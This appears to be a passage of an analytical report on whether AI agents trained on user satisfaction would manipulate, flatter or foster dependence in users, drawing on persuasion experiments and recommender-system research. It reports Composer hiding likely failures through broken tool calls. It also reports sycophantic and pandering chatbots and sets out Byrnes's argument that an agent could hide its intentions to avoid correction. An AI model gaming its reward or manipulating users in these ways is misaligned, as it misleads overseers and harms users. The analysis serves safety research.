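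In the fourth experiment, an AI model and canvassers from a fundraising firm each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage in the debates seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

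When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. But each conversation lasted only 10 to 14 minutes, whereas an agent might talk to its user every day.

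The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the experiments don't show that training on user satisfaction would teach an AI to do so. They do suggest that such training could detect an AI's influence on opinions more easily than a recommender system's, because the influence is larger. The AI moved opinions by 12.9 points out of 100, while slanted recommendations on a replica of YouTube moved them by at most 5. Detecting a 12.9-point effect takes only about a seventh as many people as detecting a 5-point one. This comparison is loose because the topics and comparison groups differed.

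Persuasion can also be legitimate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reserve "manipulation" for influence that deliberately gets around a person's reasoning. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with it. Some participants talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics for a hidden goal, while others talked to a version that had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive them.

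The model could change people's beliefs and actions, though results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much influence it had. A company that looked for such tactics could therefore miss some of the most influential conversations.

### Knowing who the user is

A feed can use a person's viewing history, but a chat model may also be able to use fears the person has told it about. The evidence conflicts on whether using such information makes a model more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better than untailored ones. They also cite earlier work by Hackenburg and others that found only small effects from personalization.

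Knowing the user may matter more for deciding whom to flatter. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded this encouragement, while treating everyone else well. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found a milder adjustment in real products. Language models played users who never stated their political ideology. The chatbots inferred it from the conversation and adjusted how much they agreed with each user and how confident they sounded about facts. The audit doesn't show that user feedback taught them to do this.

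Memory gives a model more information about the user. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy* that memory was among the areas it had tried to improve in the GPT-4o update, and that each change might have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

### Planning ahead and influencing the score

Recommender systems discover strategies by trial and error, so they may never learn one that takes months to increase engagement. An agent that can reason about consequences could work out such a strategy before training had ever rewarded it. The difficulty of learning from slow, noisy effects therefore protects such an agent's users less than it protects the users of a recommender system.

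There is little direct evidence yet on whether an AI could plan its influence over weeks. Williams and colleagues tested longer conversations, but the results were inconclusive, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied only single conversations.

An agent may also be able to affect how its performance is measured. A feed can't control which users answer a survey, but an agent that sends messages could choose when to ask for a rating. Suppose it succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks, and users rate successes 9 and failures 3. If it always asks for a rating, its average is 7.2. If it asks only after successes, its average rises to 9, even though its success rate is the same.

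Composer has already used a loophole of this kind by making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. It learned to do this in training without needing to understand Cursor's data processing. An agent that did understand it, and had permission to edit files or send emails, would have many more options.

### Checkable work and written complaints

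Some agent tasks, such as writing a program, have results that anyone can check. When the reward comes from such a check, the agent can't increase it by changing the user's opinion, so it has less incentive to tamper with the user. Video recommendations lack an equivalent check because only the viewer can say whether a video was worth watching.

Checks on an agent's work don't remove reward hacking, because the agent can still exploit the check. The check also has to be independent of the user's impression, because developers accept code that looks right, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Many requests have no check. If someone asks whether to forgive her brother, for example, the easiest thing to measure is whether she liked the answer.

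Users of chat models and agents can also explain what went wrong. Someone who swipes away a video may dislike its subject or its length, or may just be tired, and the swipe doesn't show which. In a chat, she can write that the answer ignored her budget. Jin and colleagues found that users often send corrections like this, and that training on them can help if developers filter out the bad ones. Training on these corrections should fix ordinary mistakes much faster than training on clicks does.

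But an agent can also reply to a user's complaint. It might fix the problem, or it might persuade her that there was none. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people. If the reward depends on whether the user ends up satisfied, the agent gets the same reward either way.

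### Starting values and the absence of creators

A feed that maximizes watch time has no other standard of good behaviour unless engineers add one. A chat model first learns from human writing, and developers then train it to follow rules before or alongside any training on user feedback. The model therefore often starts with decent behaviour, and the developer has a written standard for judging later versions.

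OpenAI says that it starts from principles in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them. That process produced the sycophantic GPT-4o, so written rules were not enough to prevent sycophancy. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a model that started with safety training also learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Good starting values probably delay such failures and make them easier to recognize, but continued training on approval can gradually weaken those values.

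Agents also depend less on creators than recommender systems do. Publishers and political parties adapted their posts to Facebook's ranking, but a chat model writes its own replies, which removes much of this feedback loop. The loop could return when an agent searches the web or recommends products, because websites and sellers would have reason to tailor their content to the agent. People can also try to influence the model through its training data, as Hillel and colleagues did with coordinated votes.

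A feed's owner can promote or demote arguments that other people make, whereas an AI agent can generate the arguments itself. This concentrates influence in the company that trains the model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

### Byrnes's argument about feedback

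Steven Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would give a capable agent reason to manipulate its user, and possibly to do much worse. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he makes a case that depends on four premises:

1. The agent learns to increase a reward computed from measurements, such as a step count or the user's feedback.
2. Every such reward can be increased in ways that nobody wants.
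3. A sufficiently capable planner will find those ways, and will plan around any attempt to stop it.
4. Nothing else in its training makes the agent care about people for their own sake.

Byrnes illustrates the second premise with the fitness assistant. It could get more steps by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching her step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward includes her feedback, the agent could pressure her into giving good feedback, or change her so that she gives it willingly. Byrnes thinks the two-level scheme doesn't help, because if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every reward the upper level could choose, choosing more carefully doesn't make it safe.

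For the third premise, Byrnes says engineers usually handle such failures by training an agent, seeing what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like the result. He expects this to keep working for some time, until an agent can foresee the correction and avoid it, for instance by hiding its intentions.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers with the example of a system that has to make paperclips but has human well-being as its overall goal. If it makes so many that people become distressed, he says, their feedback leads it to change what it optimizes before it covers the world in paperclips. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

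According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow agents down, since a medical study takes time however clever the agent is. Crouse reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* that they also acknowledge risks, including that future systems may be hard to interpret.

Whether Silver or Byrnes is right depends on whether the user's feedback stays independent of the agent. If the fitness assistant overworks its user and she reports a satisfaction of 2 out of 10, the upper level gives less weight to her step count, and Silver's answer works. But if the assistant has convinced her that exhaustion is a sign of progress and she reports 8, the upper level makes no correction. Silver's answer covers harms that users can recognize and report, but it doesn't address Byrnes's worry that an agent could change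 what they report.

The evidence for Byrnes's second premise is fairly good, since both Composer and Meta's chatbot learned unwanted ways to score well. The third premise is a prediction about more capable systems. Cursor's success in catching Composer's hacks isn't evidence against it, because Byrnes expects engineers to catch such failures for now. He also expects companies to train away early warning signs and conclude that they have solved the problem. This makes his argument hard to test before he thinks it would be too late.

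The fourth premise depends on how developers build the agent. Byrnes accepts that kindness in today's chat models is some evidence of good behaviour, because these models learn their habits mostly from human writing. His argument concerns agents that learn mainly from reward. A pretrained model with extensive reward training, such as Composer, falls somewhere between the two.

What an agent comes to want can also differ from what its training rewards. Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find rewarding. An agent might similarly never want to tamper with its feedback. But he sees no reason to expect such a mismatch to cancel out the faults in the reward. He thinks a safe design probably exists and says that nobody, including him, has found one.

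### The argument that chatbots favour consensus

John Burn-Murdoch, the Financial Times's data editor, is more optimistic about chatbots. According to Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026), he argues that they pull users towards mainstream and expert views, while social media pulls them towards the fringe. His argument has three premises about business:

1. Social media companies earn money from attention and can blame their users for the content.
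2. AI companies' customers usually want facts, often for important business decisions.
3. AI companies are responsible for their products' errors.

The first premise describes the incentive to maximize engagement well, but how maximizing it affects users is less clear. In the audit with bots, YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than partisan viewers' own choices, and X's ranked feed shifted opinions without increasing polarization.

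The second premise fits a business that pays for accurate financial research better than it fits a person who wants companionship in the evening. OpenAI chose the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after tests in which users preferred its replies and returned more often. The third premise works best for errors that someone can trace. A customer can show that a chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline, but she would find it much harder to show that months of the chatbot agreeing with her made her views more extreme.

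Burn-Murdoch also ran an experiment, which James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, describes and criticizes in UnHerd (2026). Language models played users and discussed politics with several chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × user's original opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's opinion

Consider a user at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, where experts are at 50.

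| Chatbot's reply | Position of the reply | User's new position |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the expert view | 50 | 74 |
| Goes halfway towards the user | 65 | 77 |
| Agrees completely | 80 | 80 |

The formula moves the user towards the experts unless the chatbot agrees with her completely or is even more extreme than she is. It partly allows for sycophancy, because a more agreeable reply moves her less, although Rosen-Birch says that Burn-Murdoch ignores it. But under the formula, complete agreement doesn't change her view, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people who got agreement became surer they were right.

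Rosen-Birch also objects to the weight of 20 per cent. He says that Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of models instructed to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that only about 15 per cent of the AI's initial effect remained after several months. If the effect of an ordinary conversation faded at the same rate, the weight would fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

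*AI Pandering* provides contrary evidence, since the chatbots it tested moved towards users' initial views in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. But that audit also used language models in place of people, so it measured what chatbots say and not how users respond. A chatbot could also agree with someone's general outlook while correcting some of her factual errors.

Burn-Murdoch's argument is therefore plausible for factual questions from customers who can check the answers and would leave if the answers were wrong. It doesn't show that chatbots in general bring people closer to experts. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that a chatbot can shift many people's views in whatever direction its developer or operator chooses, and users are poor at spotting false claims, so there is little reason to expect them to resist.

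### What a weak optimizer can show

The field experiments on feeds found limited changes in people's politics, and no direct evidence that feeds had learned to cause them. These findings offer limited reassurance about agents, because most feeds have had little ability to optimize long-term influence. X's ranker predicts immediate responses, YouTube's reinforcement learner optimized for outcomes a few hours ahead, and even Kuaishou's retention system could adjust only eight weights.

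Finding no manipulation by today's recommender systems is only weak evidence that powerful agents trained on user satisfaction wouldn't manipulate people, because today's systems may be too weak to do it detectably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such agents would manipulate people. She expects experiments on today's feeds to find signs of manipulation 10 per cent of the time if the agents would, and to find false signs 5 per cent of the time if they wouldn't. If the experiments find nothing, her estimate should fall only to 49 per cent. If the feeds were powerful enough to raise the 10 per cent figure to 80 per cent, the same result should lower her estimate to 17 per cent.

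Abilities can also appear suddenly when a limit disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI only matched expert debaters when it was slowed down, so testing only that version would have missed its advantage over them at full speed. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, selection increased the change in users' interests only when the networks were more than 60 per cent accurate.

Recommender systems are weaker optimizers than agents that can plan, so the harmful strategies they learn are better evidence about agents than the ones they miss. If a simple ranker can learn that angry arguments raise its score, a stronger system with the same reward can probably learn it too, although it might not act on it if it finds a harmless strategy that scores even better. An agent that can plan might also discover complicated strategies that a feed never found.

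The evidence from recommender feeds mostly leaves open whether strong agents will manipulate people, and none of this is evidence that they will. Tests that compare weaker and stronger models under the same reward would be more informative. Williams and colleagues began this work by training larger models, which also learned harmful behaviour, but they used only simulated users.

### A longer horizon for chatbots

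After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This could reduce flattery, much as longer studies led Google to show fewer adverts.

The difficulty is that a longer horizon also rewards changes in the user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a new business and rates it out of 10 every week. The chatbot can behave in three ways:

- Flattery earns a 9 in the first week, then a 5 every week as problems with the business appear.
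- Honest advice earns a 6 in the first week, then a 7 every week as the advice proves useful.
- Encouraging her to rely on the chatbot instead of her colleagues earns a 5 for four weeks, then a 9 every week because she no longer trusts anyone else's judgement.

| Weeks counted | Flattery | Honest advice | Encouraging reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| 7 | 39 | 48 | 47 |
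| 8 | 44 | 55 | 56 |
| 26 | 134 | 181 | 218 |

Training on one or two weeks of a user's ratings favours flattery. Training on three to seven weeks favours honest advice, but training on eight or more favours making the user dependent. Extending the period enough to expose flattery can therefore reward dependence, which is worse.

OpenAI couldn't rely on finding a safe middle range of horizons. If the user became dependent after only one week, no horizon would favour honest advice. Some users would also become dependent sooner than others, so the same horizon might protect one person and harm another.

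The user can also change in less sinister ways. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone who lets an agent suggest her holidays, courses and reading may have many weak or uncertain preferences. The agent could earn higher ratings for years by steering her early towards things that are easy for it to provide. She might be happy with the result, and her ratings wouldn't show what she would have come to enjoy without that steering.

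When a user asks a chatbot for advice about her business, OpenAI could measure something other than her satisfaction, such as whether the company is still solvent after a year. That would penalize both flattery and bad advice without directly rewarding her dependence on the chatbot. No such measure exists for many of the things people discuss with a chatbot, including loneliness, grief and whether to leave a partner.
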